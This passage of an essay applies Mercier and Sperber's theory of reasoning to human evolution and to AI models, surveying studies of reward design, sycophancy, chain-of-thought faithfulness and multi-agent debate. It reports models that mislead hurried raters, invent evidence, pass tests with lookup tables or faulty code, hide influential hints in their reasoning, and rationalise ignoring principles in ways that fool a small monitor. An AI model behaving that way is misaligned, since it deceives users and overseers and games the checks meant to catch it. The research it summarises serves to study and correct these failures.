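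For example, suppose people without an ability raise two surviving children on average. One in ten people with the ability decides to have no children, while the rest raise 2.3 each because they plan or argue better. The average for people with the ability is 0.9 × 2.3 = 2.07, so the ability spreads. If the rest raised only 2.2 children each, the average would be 1.98 and the ability would become rarer. The researcher could be one of the ten per cent, whatever the ability evolved for.

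### Arguing to show that one can spot a lie

Jean-Louis Dessalles made the strongest objection to the idea that arguing benefits the group. In *Reasoning as a lie detection device* (2011), a commentary on Mercier and Sperber's paper, he agrees that private reasoning is a by-product of arguing but asks what arguing is for. He takes them to say that it improves the knowledge people share, and objects that "shared knowledge belongs to the phenotype of no one", whereas natural selection works on the traits of individuals. A speaker who wants to correct her own beliefs has no need to do it in public, and it is unclear what she gains by correcting other people's.

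Dessalles proposes that people first checked what others said for contradictions to catch liars. Speakers then risked seeming to contradict themselves, so they learned to restore consistency by arguing. Both abilities became ways to gain status, because exposing a lie or surviving an accusation of lying impressed listeners. Dessalles treats better knowledge as a side effect of this process.

He thinks this explains why people argue so much, often about trivial things, and why they are better at finding faults in other people's reasoning than in their own. It could also explain why people deal with one contradiction at a time, whereas computer programs that compare options usually consider many in parallel. He also points to the commentaries in the journal. He says the commentators care about scientific knowledge, but most care even more about showing that they can find a flaw, and he doubts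 that they would contribute if the journal left out their names.

Mercier and Sperber reply that he has misread them. They think speakers argue for their own advantage, and that sharing true information is often to their advantage, for instance when people have to coordinate. They accept that people show off by arguing, as they do by running or fighting, but think these performances are worth watching only because the abilities are useful for something else.

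This seems right, since listeners would have little reason to admire someone who catches liars unless lies harmed them. But it doesn't rule out that status is now most of what speakers gain. Anonymous arguments might help separate the two explanations. People who argue mainly for status should lose interest when nobody will know who made the argument, while people who argue to change what others do should keep going whenever they care about the outcome, for example in an unsigned leaflet about a new road. The speaker benefits under both explanations, and neither makes reasoning a tool for private planning.

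### Could groups or cultures be the beneficiaries?

In *The enduring enigma of reason*, Dutilh Novaes also disputes Mercier and Sperber's claim that reasoning must be an adaptation of individuals, not groups. A trait can spread because groups that have more of it grow faster, even if it disadvantages the individuals who have it. Suppose open argument helps everyone in a group find food but takes the arguer some effort. A group of 100 people with 80 open arguers could then grow faster than a group of 100 with only 20.

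| | Descendants per arguer | Descendants per other person | Share of arguers before | Share of arguers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group with 80 arguers | 1.5 | 1.6 | 80% | 79% |
| Group with 20 arguers | 1.0 | 1.1 | 20% | 19% |
| Both groups together | | | 50% | 54% |

Arguers become less common within each group but more common overall, because the group with more of them grows faster. This can continue only if people keep forming new groups that differ in how many arguers they have. Otherwise, arguers eventually become less common overall too. Many biologists doubt that these conditions were common enough in human evolution to matter much.

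Frankish also thinks that reasoning may have evolved mainly for thinking together. He points out that early societies depended on collective action, which individual projects might have disrupted. If he is right, reasoning did not evolve to support projects like the researcher's. But Mercier and Sperber's theory doesn't require selection between groups, because it holds that a speaker who persuades and a listener who learns something both gain as individuals.

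Dutilh Novaes suggests instead that social and cultural environments may shape how people produce and evaluate arguments together. That could explain why pupils who debated for months learned to consider objections. On this view, the effects of reasoning depend partly on the institutions in which people learned it. Law schools, for example, train people to argue for a client, and good seminars reward them for changing their minds. Mercier and Sperber partly allow for this, since they suspect that the role of reasoning in cultural communication varies greatly between cultures. If culture does much of the shaping, who benefits from reasoning may also vary from place to place, and a person may learn habits of argument that serve an employer or a church better than they serve the person.

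### The researcher again

The researcher who gives up having children for her work could be reasoning for any of these purposes. On Rolls's account, she compares the next ten years with and without a child, and benefits if she compares them well. Mercier and Sperber would expect her to find many of her reasons later, when her parents ask about grandchildren. She still benefits if they stop asking or think better of her. Frankish would expect her to collect reasons for the day when a friend brings a baby to the laboratory and she starts to doubt her decision, which helps her only if the decision was a good one. If Dessalles is right, she might win respect at dinner by answering every objection, whatever she had decided.

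She stands to gain on all four accounts, but her genes would gain little on any of them. Only Rolls's account requires that reasoning changed what she did, and for that she must have compared the two lives before making up her mind.

She may also have got the goal from someone else. Suppose that at 25 she expected to have a family, and an older colleague argued that the disease they studied would kill thousands more people if nobody spent the next decade on it. On Mercier and Sperber's theory, the colleague had to start from something she already accepted, perhaps that she would want others to do the same for her if she were ill. Her concern for sick people may well have come from gene-specified rewards and ordinary learning, but the goal of spending ten years on this disease did not, and she might never have thought of it alone.

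This would fill the gap in Rolls's account about where new goals come from. It also weakens the numbered argument. If the colleague persuaded her, reasoning did help her overrule a gene-specified reward, but it was not an independent route because it took two people.

A goal that comes from someone else's argument may serve that person's interests. The colleague may want to keep a good scientist in the laboratory, and her parents may want grandchildren. Epistemic vigilance gives her some protection, but the experiments in which listeners judged arguments well mostly used puzzles with provable answers. Nobody can prove that a life in science is better than a family. She would probably do best to hear from both sides and from someone who has nothing to gain from her choice.

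One way to test whether her reasons led to her decision is to see what she does if they turn out to be false. If the fellowship allows a three-year delay, and nobody else will take over the project in the meantime, a person who had decided for those reasons should at least reconsider. If she immediately finds another reason instead, the first ones were probably meant for her parents.

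## What does training reward in the reasoning of AI models?

Choosing what to reward when training an AI model is loosely similar to choosing a selection pressure in evolution. Nobody can rerun human evolution under a different pressure, but developers can reward a language model, a program that produces text, for getting the right answer or for pleasing the reader. Researchers can then study the reasoning that results.

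### How a chain of thought earns a reward

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, most of it written by people, including proofs, textbooks, interviews, novels and quarrels on internet forums. It usually does better on hard problems if it writes out some steps before it answers. AI researchers call these steps the chain of thought.

Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought, mostly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, each attempt gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more common. AI researchers use "reasoning" loosely to mean writing out steps on the way to an answer. Mercier and Sperber's definition requires awareness of reasons, and nobody knows whether a model has that awareness.

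The score can come from a simple program or from a second model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, calls a reward verifiable when a simple program can compute it, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or by running tests on code. For open-ended requests, no program can tell a good answer from a bad one, so developers usually train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer and use its predictions as the score.

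The Chinese company DeepSeek used both rule-based rewards and rewards for human preference. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek first built DeepSeek-R1-Zero with only rule-based rewards, for correct answers and the right format. It avoided reward models because the model being trained can learn to exploit their flaws, which is a form of reward hacking. R1-Zero began to check its own work and change strategy, although DeepSeek had not rewarded it for doing so. The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, also went through a round of reinforcement learning for human preference, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains.

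### Solving problems and winning approval

Rewarding a model for correct answers resembles natural selection for solitary problem-solving, because the reasoning doesn't have to convince anyone, while rewarding it for approval resembles selection for persuading a listener. This is only an analogy, but it leads to predictions. Models rewarded for approval should get better at making wrong answers look right, while models rewarded for correct answers should look for mistakes in their own work and show less myside bias. If Mercier and Sperber are right that nobody would design a solitary reasoner around dialogue, training that rewards only correct answers should not produce chains of thought that read like conversations.

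The analogy with persuasion is imperfect, because Mercier and Sperber's speaker is trying to change someone's mind, while the easiest way to please people is often to agree with them. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied how rewards for approval lead models to endorse users' false beliefs. In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is how strongly training favours high-reward responses, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

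For example, suppose a model goes along with a user's mistake 30 per cent of the time, and β is 1.

- If agreeing earns one point more than correcting the user, agreement rises to 0.3e / (0.3e + 0.7), or about 54 per cent.
- If correcting the user earns one point more, agreement falls to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7e), or about 14 per cent.

To see which case is more common, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They scored the responses with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, so the models usually scored correction higher, but far from reliably. Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's mistake.

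In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) came closer to Mercier and Sperber's speaker by using a reward model that predicted how far a reply would change someone's opinion. In conversations with British adults about politics, the system generated at least a dozen replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. With openly available models that had only basic training for conversation, this moved opinions 2.3 percentage points further and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. It increased the persuasiveness of commercial models much less. The most persuasive instruction was to offer many facts and pieces of evidence. Telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. Listeners seem to have responded to reasons, as Mercier and Sperber would expect, but selecting replies for their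 effect made the claims somewhat less accurate.

Before reasoning models became common, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that training could make people approve more of a model's answers while barely making more of them correct. The researchers trained a model to answer questions about long passages and gave people three minutes to judge each answer. With one of the reward models, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41 to 65 per cent. The model had learned to pick out evidence that suited its answers or to invent it.

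In the same study, a programming model earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which were chosen because the human judges tended to rely on a few simple tests. The model learned to write faulty programs that passed those two tests. The reward was verifiable because a program checked the answers, but that check could be satisfied as easily as a listener in a hurry.

### Dialogue inside a chain of thought

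Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, tested something close to the prediction about dialogue. They collected chains of thought from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's smaller QwQ-32B, on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects. For comparison, they gave the same problems to ordinary models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B-IT, which were trained from the same base models as the two reasoning models.

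Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then counted four kinds of behaviour in each text: asking a question and answering it, shifting to another perspective, setting perspectives in conflict, and reconciling them. R1's texts were 35 percentage points more likely than V3's to contain more than one question with its answer, 21 points more likely to contain repeated shifts of perspective, and 19 points more likely to contain repeated reconciliation. The same gaps between QwQ-32B and Qwen were larger, at 46, 38 and 34 points, and the gap for conflict between perspectives was 29 points. These figures allow for differences in length, so the gaps are not just a result of the reasoning models writing more. R1 also showed these behaviours more often on harder problems.

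It is less clear whether these texts contain anything like several speakers. The definition of conflict covered phrases such as "Wait, that can't be right", which a person checking a sum alone might also write. The researchers tested Gemini on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed, and its estimates of the number of speakers were close to the true number. This shows that Gemini can count speakers when there are several, but it doesn't establish that a chain of thought has more than one.

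To find out whether the behaviour improves accuracy, Kim and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of components. They chose a component that is active when a speaker expresses surprise, as with "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model solved 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and weakening the component lowered it to 23.8 per cent. Strengthening it also produced more dialogue-like behaviour and more checking of results, though in their statistical analysis the researchers attributed only about a fifth of the gain to checking and similar strategies.

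The doubling came from strengthening one component that the researchers had picked out. When they strengthened randomly chosen components instead, conversational ones improved accuracy by only about four percentage points more than others. That difference is a better estimate of what conversation in general contributes. They ran this test on a much smaller model trained to imitate R1, not on R1 itself.

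In their last set of experiments, Kim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the same kind of puzzle. Nine-tenths of the reward was for a correct answer and the rest for the right format. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent, and the model increasingly asked itself questions and set perspectives against each other, though it hardly ever reconciled them. They also first trained some models on solutions written as dialogue, and others on solutions to the same problems written in a single voice. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the dialogue group's accuracy was 38 per cent and the single-voice group's was 28 per cent. With another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the figures after 150 steps were 40 and 18 per cent. The Qwen model that had seen no solutions beforehand eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues.

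These experiments count against Mercier and Sperber's idea that dialogue would be an odd design for a solitary reasoner, because dialogue increased even though nobody rewarded it. They give little evidence about whether it would arise without a history of argument. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, training can only multiply the probability of something the model already writes, and a model that has read millions of human arguments already writes objections and replies. Dialogue in these models may therefore be an exaptation, an existing trait put to a new use, as feathers were for flight. That would fit Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran's view of reasoning as conversation turned inward.

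A better test would be to train a model on text without conversation or argument, reward it only for correct answers, and see whether two-sided reasoning appeared. This would be hard to do because so much human writing responds to what someone else has said.

### Does the text reveal what produced the answer?

One way to test whether a person's reasons mattered is to change them and see what the person decides. In a related method for AI models, researchers add something to a question that changes the model's answer, then check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

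In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer that the hint suggested. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in about 70 per cent of these cases, and individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. The rate was 79 per cent when the hint was a leaked answer key, 54 per cent when it was a Stanford professor's opinion, and 36 per cent when it was a claim that the model had given that answer before.

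Young extended a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young's figure for R1 was 75 per cent, perhaps because the new hints were more explicit. Classifying the same texts a second way also raised Young's overall average from 70 to 83 per cent. The rates therefore depend heavily on the hints and the method of classification, and no single number describes the models' faithfulness, which is how accurately their chains of thought reflect what produced their answers. But in every version of the test, the models failed to mention the hint in many cases.

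Young also searched for keywords in the chain of thought and in the final answer given to the user. About 88 per cent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 29 per cent of the answers. This looks like the behaviour of a person who keeps an embarrassing reason private and gives a respectable one in public. However, final answers are short and leave out most of the chain of thought, so their length may explain most of the gap.

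*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that unfaithful reasoning also appears when nobody plants a hint. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that models' explanations help others predict what the models will do. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. These findings can both be true, because an explanation can be informative and still leave out something that mattered.

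Neither kind of reward gives a model much reason to make its reasoning complete. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that a reward for the final answer is the same whether the derivation is real or an imitation. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests that this may be why models sometimes guess an answer to a science question and then check that it fits, but it does not test this explanation. Guessing and checking is a sensible way to solve a problem alone, but the guess itself is not a reason for the answer.

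*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to repair faulty code and were rewarded for passing tests they could see. The models learned to write lookup tables containing the expected results. They soon passed nearly all the visible tests, but accuracy on hidden tests levelled off at about 32 per cent. With ordinary reinforcement learning, their chains of thought almost never mentioned the lookup tables. Changes to the training made models mention the tables more often but did not stop them using them.

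### Justifying what training rewarded

A chain of thought could also accurately record reasoning that is one-sided. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, call this motivated reasoning, the term psychologists use for it in people. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, to prefer certain answers. They rewarded one version for recommending a larger payoff later over a smaller one now, and another for the reverse. Other versions were rewarded for cautious choices, risky choices or compliance with harmful requests. They then gave each version written principles that required the opposite of what it had learned.

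As training went on, the models followed the principles less and found more ways to justify ignoring them. One model had learned to take the immediate payoff, and when its principles favoured long-term benefit, it wrote, "I may not even need it in a year". Another decided that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so raise awareness of racism.

In four of the five versions, a simple rule set the reward according to the recommendation, not how convincing the reasons were. Motivated reasoning appeared even though nobody had selected the models for persuading anyone, which the analogy with natural selection did not predict. It may be enough that a model already leans towards a conclusion and then has to give reasons under rules that favour a different one. If the same is true of people, one-sided reasoning is weaker evidence that reasoning evolved for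 arguing. But these models had learned how to make excuses from human text, so the experiment cannot show that a reasoner that hadn't would make them.

The experiment is also limited because Howe and Carroll used one small model and ran each version once. In the main tests, they asked the model to state the answer it believed correct before going through the principles, which could lead it to defend that answer. When they told it only to follow the principles, it complied more often, and the trend was less regular.

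Howe and Carroll also tested how a listener would respond, using a small model as a monitor to judge whether each response followed the principles. In some cases the monitor noticed a violation when it saw only the final answer, but approved the same answer after reading the chain of thought. These cases became more common with training. A more capable monitor was misled in at most two of about 60 cases. Mercier and Sperber's arms race between speakers and listeners would stop here, because a monitor that developers keep small to save money does not improve along with the model it checks.

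### Proofs and arguments

By late 2026, AI models were settling open questions in mathematics. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a function built from polynomials has an inverse of the same kind. In July 2026, researchers announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the AI model Fable, that can be verified with a short calculation. Other systems, which combine a model that proposes steps with a program that checks proofs, now prove open conjectures. The proof checker takes the place of a listener but accepts only valid steps, so flattery and selective evidence bring no reward.

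Strong general reasoning does not automatically carry over to arguing with people. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) tested models on seven tasks based on research papers, peer reviews and grant proposals, including finding the arguments in a text and writing rebuttals. Even leading models struggled, but they improved substantially when researchers explicitly trained them in the steps of arguing. This fits the prediction that rewarding correct answers trains models to solve problems rather than to argue. The models may also have struggled because recognizing which objections matter in a field requires knowing a lot about it.

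Correct proofs can also leave human readers without reasons they can use. Chuma and colleagues report that the mathematician Terence Tao has observed that people who get results by prompting an AI model often can't answer questions about those results. Valérie had to start from what Paul already knew, but a proof can pass a proof checker without starting from what a reader knows.

Chuma and colleagues, who are promoting their own computer memory system, apply Mercier and Sperber's theory and call a language model a sophist that produces conviction without knowledge. That description fits the model that defended wrong answers to hurried readers fairly well, but it doesn't fit the counterexample, which is correct whether or not it convinces anyone.

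### Where the comparison with people breaks down

A model lacks the evolved vigilance of a human listener, so any caution it has comes from its training text and later training. In Young's experiments, hints led models to switch to a wrong answer in 20 to 45 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Not all of this is gullibility, since a person might also reasonably trust a hint attributed to a Stanford professor. But rewarding a model for solving problems that contain no deception gives it little practice in noticing deception.

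Models also lack the division between genes and individual on which the planner view depends. A model's training reward is not a gene, and whether a model has interests that a plan could serve is an open question. The closest parallel is in Howe and Carroll's experiments, where what training had rewarded conflicted with what the written principles required, but people had chosen both the rewards and the principles.

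Unlike natural selection, developers can also deliberately change a reward when they notice its effects. Shapira and colleagues propose penalising a model for agreeing with a false belief. In the example above, where agreeing earned one extra point, a one-point penalty would return agreement to its original 30 per cent. They have proved that their correction is the smallest change that prevents agreement from increasing, but they have not tested it in training, and it would need a reliable way to detect agreement.

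Until someone makes such a correction, a model may pursue a goal that nobody intended. The developers in the code-repair experiment wanted working programs, but their reward was just as high for lookup tables.

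## Do AI models reason better by arguing with one another?

Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts that one-sided speakers and fair listeners will do better together than either would alone. Researchers can test this with more control on AI models than on people, because they can decide who takes part in a discussion, what each participant knows and how much computation each one uses.

### How models debate

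In some debates, several models answer a question separately, read one another's answers and arguments, and answer again. After a few rounds, researchers take a vote among the models or score each one's final answer. In other debates, two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge, who can be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debates before a judge in 2018, as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, and Mercier and Sperber's theory depends on a similar assumption.

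*TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making AI systems' reasoning easier to check, uses the theory to argue that these systems should be designed so that one side proposes a claim and another tests it.

### A test built on the theory

In the master's thesis *Social Reasoning in Machines*, Pecher (2026) set out to test the argumentative theory on language models. Earlier debates between models had given inconsistent results. Pecher suspected this was because researchers mostly used copies of the same large model and encouraged them to cooperate, while the theory calls for different views and real criticism.

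Four models of very different sizes answered 100 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, such as what happens to people who swallow gum. Each model then criticised every other model's answer and revised its own, for four rounds. The instructions told critics to point out mistakes, not to say whether they agreed. Overall, the models' scores rose and moved closer together. Pecher then changed one part of the debate at a time:

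- When critics offered irrelevant information instead of criticism, the larger models barely changed and the smaller ones got worse.
- When each model revised its answers alone, scores stayed nearly constant.
- When the instructions told models not to revise their answers, scores again stayed nearly constant, except that one model improved anyway.
- When four copies of the same model debated, they did not improve. Pecher tried this with a small, a medium-sized and a large model, and the small and medium-sized ones tended to get worse.

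This is the pattern the theory predicts, but Pecher ran each condition only three times and did no significance tests, so chance may explain some of the differences. The most detailed analysis covers just ten questions. Over four rounds, the four models gave 14 more right answers out of 160 when they debated than when they revised alone. The largest model gave seven fewer, and the other three together gave 21 more. Pecher points out that the largest model had no better critic to learn from. The human group experiments also left it unclear what the best reasoner in a group gains.

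Pecher also checked whether good criticism was followed by good answers. The next answer was right after about 90 per cent of the criticisms that supported the right answer, and after 53 per cent of the rest. Easy questions could account for much of this difference, since critics and the models they criticise both tend to get them right. The models did worst on questions of pure memory, such as what exactly the Queen says to her mirror in the 1937 film of *Snow White*, where they had no reasons to offer each other and did not address each other's points.

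### The same computation without the debate

In Pecher's setup, a debate between four models over four rounds requires 68 pieces of text per question. Pecher did not test how well the models could do with the same amount of computation but no conversation.

The usual test compares argument with voting, in which a model answers the same question many times, with some randomness, and researchers take the most common answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each attempt has an independent 60 per cent chance of being right. The majority of nine attempts will then be right about 73 per cent of the time. If each attempt has a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be right about 27 per cent of the time. Voting therefore makes a model that is usually right more reliable, without any argument.

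*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) made this comparison with 23 freely available models. Three copies of each model debated for three rounds, producing nine answers. The same model then wrote nine separate answers, which the researchers combined by vote or, for biographies, by pooling the claims. The table gives the average percentage correct, which for biographies is the share of checkable claims that were true.

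| Task | One answer | Debate | Nine separate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic knowledge | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Writing biographies | 54.6 | 55.6 | 64.6 |

Debate did better than a single answer but never clearly better than nine separate ones, and it used 3.4 times as much text because the models had to read each other's answers. Models switched from wrong to right in 7.6 per cent of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0 per cent. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange.

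Pecher's results suggest that debate needs different models, so the mixed teams are the most relevant test. When three different models debated, they overturned 64 per cent of the wrong majorities they started with, compared with 43 per cent for copies of one model. But they scored about one point lower than a vote over nine separate answers from the same three models. Different models make different mistakes, and voting can take advantage of that without any discussion.

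Other comparisons mostly agree. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), three models answered hard exam questions. They scored 67, 65 and 48 per cent when they revised their own work in isolation, and 61, 62 and 45 per cent when they debated copies of themselves. Debate also took more than twice as much text. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) re-examined nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a group of models had beaten a single attempt by one model. In 53 of these, the group lost its lead when compared with repeated attempts by one model. Most of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the proportion may be lower in the field as a whole. *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) reports that debate generally beat single models on three benchmarks, but the single models did not get the same amount of computation.

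Some of these tests leave out the exchange of reasons, which Mercier and Sperber think matters most. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave the single model and the debaters the same amount of thinking, but had the debaters think in private and output only a final answer, so the critics saw their opponent's answer without the reasons for it. When people share answers without reasons, a surprising right answer spreads little or not at all. Ferreira and colleagues' models did read each other's reasoning, but still did no better than a vote.

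Sajjadi Mohammadabadi offers a simple mathematical model of why debate sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. If in each round 30 per cent of the AI models with a wrong answer switch to the right one, and 10 per cent of those with the right answer switch to a wrong one, accuracy moves towards 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75 per cent, wherever it starts. A group that starts at 60 per cent rises to 66 per cent after one round, and a group that starts at 85 per cent falls to 81 per cent. If no model ever gives up a right answer, accuracy can only rise. In the human experiments with logic puzzles, almost nobody gave up a right answer.

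### Copies agree too easily

Voting works in these tests because the models are usually right. On the selection task, about one person in ten succeeds alone, so most members of a group of five would be right less than 1 per cent of the time. A person who has the right answer is nearly always outnumbered and needs arguments to persuade the others, which makes the selection task a better test of whether debate helps.

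In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026) had groups of three models discuss versions of the task by chat and compared them with the 500 human chats in DeliData. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 according to how many cards it got right. The average human score rose by 0.12 during discussion, and the models' average rose by between 0.02 and 0.12, depending on the group. When only one of the three models started with the right answer, about half the groups finished with an average below that model's starting score. When all three started with the right answer, their average fell by 0.1. Compared with people, the models followed the majority more, settled earlier and were less likely to mention a card that only one of them had chosen.

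Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave each model the answer that a real participant had held before the discussion. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51 per cent of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85 per cent of the model groups and 96 per cent of groups whose models reasoned at length before replying. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", the share of these last groups that agreed on a wrong answer rose from 12 to 74 per cent.

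In another version, the models could not see each other's messages. Of the reasoning groups, 91 per cent still ended with the same answer, although their members had started with different answers given by real people. They agreed because they were copies of one model, and persuasion played little part. Chuma and colleagues describe a person's exchange with a language model as outwardly a dialogue but structurally solitary, which fits a group of copies even better.

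Copies of a model can still have different information, and discussion ought to help most when they do. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which had to choose between four candidates. Every copy saw the same four pieces of evidence for a wrong candidate, plus two of the six pieces for the right one. A single copy that saw all the evidence chose correctly 92.5 per cent of the time. The five copies chose correctly only 18 per cent of the time after discussion, which is worse than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. When they voted without discussion, they were right 1 per cent of the time, so talking may have helped a little. But only 6 per cent of the discussions included all the evidence that some copies lacked.

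In Mercier and Sperber's theory, arguing improves reasoning only when people disagree, share some interest and judge arguments soundly. Copies of one model usually agree before long, while teams of different models do better. The models seem to share an interest in the right answer, in the loose sense that none loses anything when another is right. But a model has less reason than a human listener to judge arguments soundly, because it loses nothing by believing a false one, and training for approval may have rewarded it for agreeing.

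### People and models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested how well people and models judge arguments. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true statement and another for the false one, with three turns each. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, also Claude Opus 4.5, assigned to argue for either the true or the false statement.

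The researchers wanted some judges to hold true beliefs and others false ones, so they asked people which of two general claims they accepted, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one, and kept roughly equal numbers on each side. They told some of the AI judges to hold either the true or the false general belief and gave others no such instruction. Every judge chose between the two specific statements before and after the debate or the conversation with the adviser.

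| Judges | Right before and after a debate | Right before and after an adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no belief assigned | 85% → 79% | 84% → 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, belief assigned | 52% → 51% | 52% → 48% |

Of the 92 people who read a debate, 19 changed from the wrong statement to the right one and four did the reverse. Of the 80 who questioned an adviser, 16 changed to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. People seem to judge better when they hear both sides, but a smaller share of the debate readers happened to start with the right statement, which left them more room to improve. Fifty-eight per cent of the debate readers and 49 per cent of the others ended with the right statement, a difference that chance could easily explain in samples this small.

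The AI judges differed widely. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent after a debate, while that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to move further towards whatever belief the researchers had assigned. Its accuracy rose from 91 to 93 per cent when that belief was true and fell from 13 to 8 per cent when it was false. This resembles the polarisation in the death penalty experiment. But the researchers had told the model to stay true to its belief and also to revise it if the reasons were strong enough, so the shift may show obedience more than biased judgement.

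Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps judges most when they learn something new from it. Most of the facts were probably in the AI judges' training data but new to people. This explanation fits earlier experiments, in which debate helped AI judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not.

Some AI judges also discussed the debate in panels. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 26 per cent of the time and corrected a wrong one 18 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 19 and 26 per cent. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven judges from 58 to 64 per cent. Variety therefore made discussion more useful here, which it had not done in Ferreira and colleagues' debates, though the mixed panels also differed in the personal characteristics that the researchers had assigned.

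People who talked in small groups after reading a debate did not improve further. Perhaps they had already read the arguments they would otherwise have had to find for each other.

### Questions nobody can prove

In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, Giovannelli and Kent (2026) think that researchers have tested debate on the wrong kind of question. They argue that debate is more valuable on questions where better reasoning could in principle overturn any position, as in ethics. When a question has a provable answer, a vote can give most of the benefit of debate.

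In their system, each model reasons from a different view of what counts as knowledge. It writes down its thesis, its claims, the evidence and assumptions behind them, and known objections. Each claim gets a strength between 0 and 1, and no claim can be stronger than its weakest support. The models attack each other's positions and revise their own, each aiming to make its thesis as strong as possible. By default, the strength of a thesis with n claims is their average strength multiplied by n / (n + 1). A thesis with one claim of strength 0.9 scores 0.45, and a thesis with four claims of strength 0.7 scores 0.56.

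The formula rewards a model for adding arguments to its own side, much as the need to persuade encourages speakers to do in Mercier and Sperber's theory. The other models' attacks have to supply the criticism that a demanding listener would. A separate model then judges the exchange by a system of logic and ethics that the user has chosen, and Giovannelli and Kent found that this choice determined the overall direction of the debate. This is to be expected for questions without provable answers, but it means that the experiments can't show that the models came any closer to the truth. If someone asked such a system whether to have a child or take a fellowship, the answer would depend heavily on the ethics chosen for the judge.

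### Do these results tell us anything about people?

Pecher concludes that the argumentative theory probably describes something universal rather than a quirk of human evolution, but the evidence doesn't support this. Mercier and Sperber make a claim about what reasoning did for people's ancestors, and debates between models can't establish that. The models also learned to argue from human writing, so they are not an independent example of reasoners who benefit from argument. Most of these results are therefore only about how to design AI systems.

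Results from AI debates bear on one general idea behind the theory, that dividing the work between one-sided speakers and fair listeners is an efficient way to find the truth. It often isn't efficient for models, because a developer can get nine fairly independent answers from one model with less computation than a debate takes. A person can't do the same, since someone who has failed the selection task once will probably fail it again in the same way. Arguing with others may be worthwhile for people partly because they can't easily get a second opinion from themselves.

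The people who judged Carro and colleagues' debates provide more direct evidence about human reasoning. They often started with a mistaken opinion, and those with the wrong general belief improved from 20 to 44 per cent on the specific questions. Mercier and Sperber's theory requires that listeners can change their minds in this way. But most of the judges had only a weak opinion about topics such as 3D-printed organs, and people find it harder to listen fairly to arguments about something they care about.
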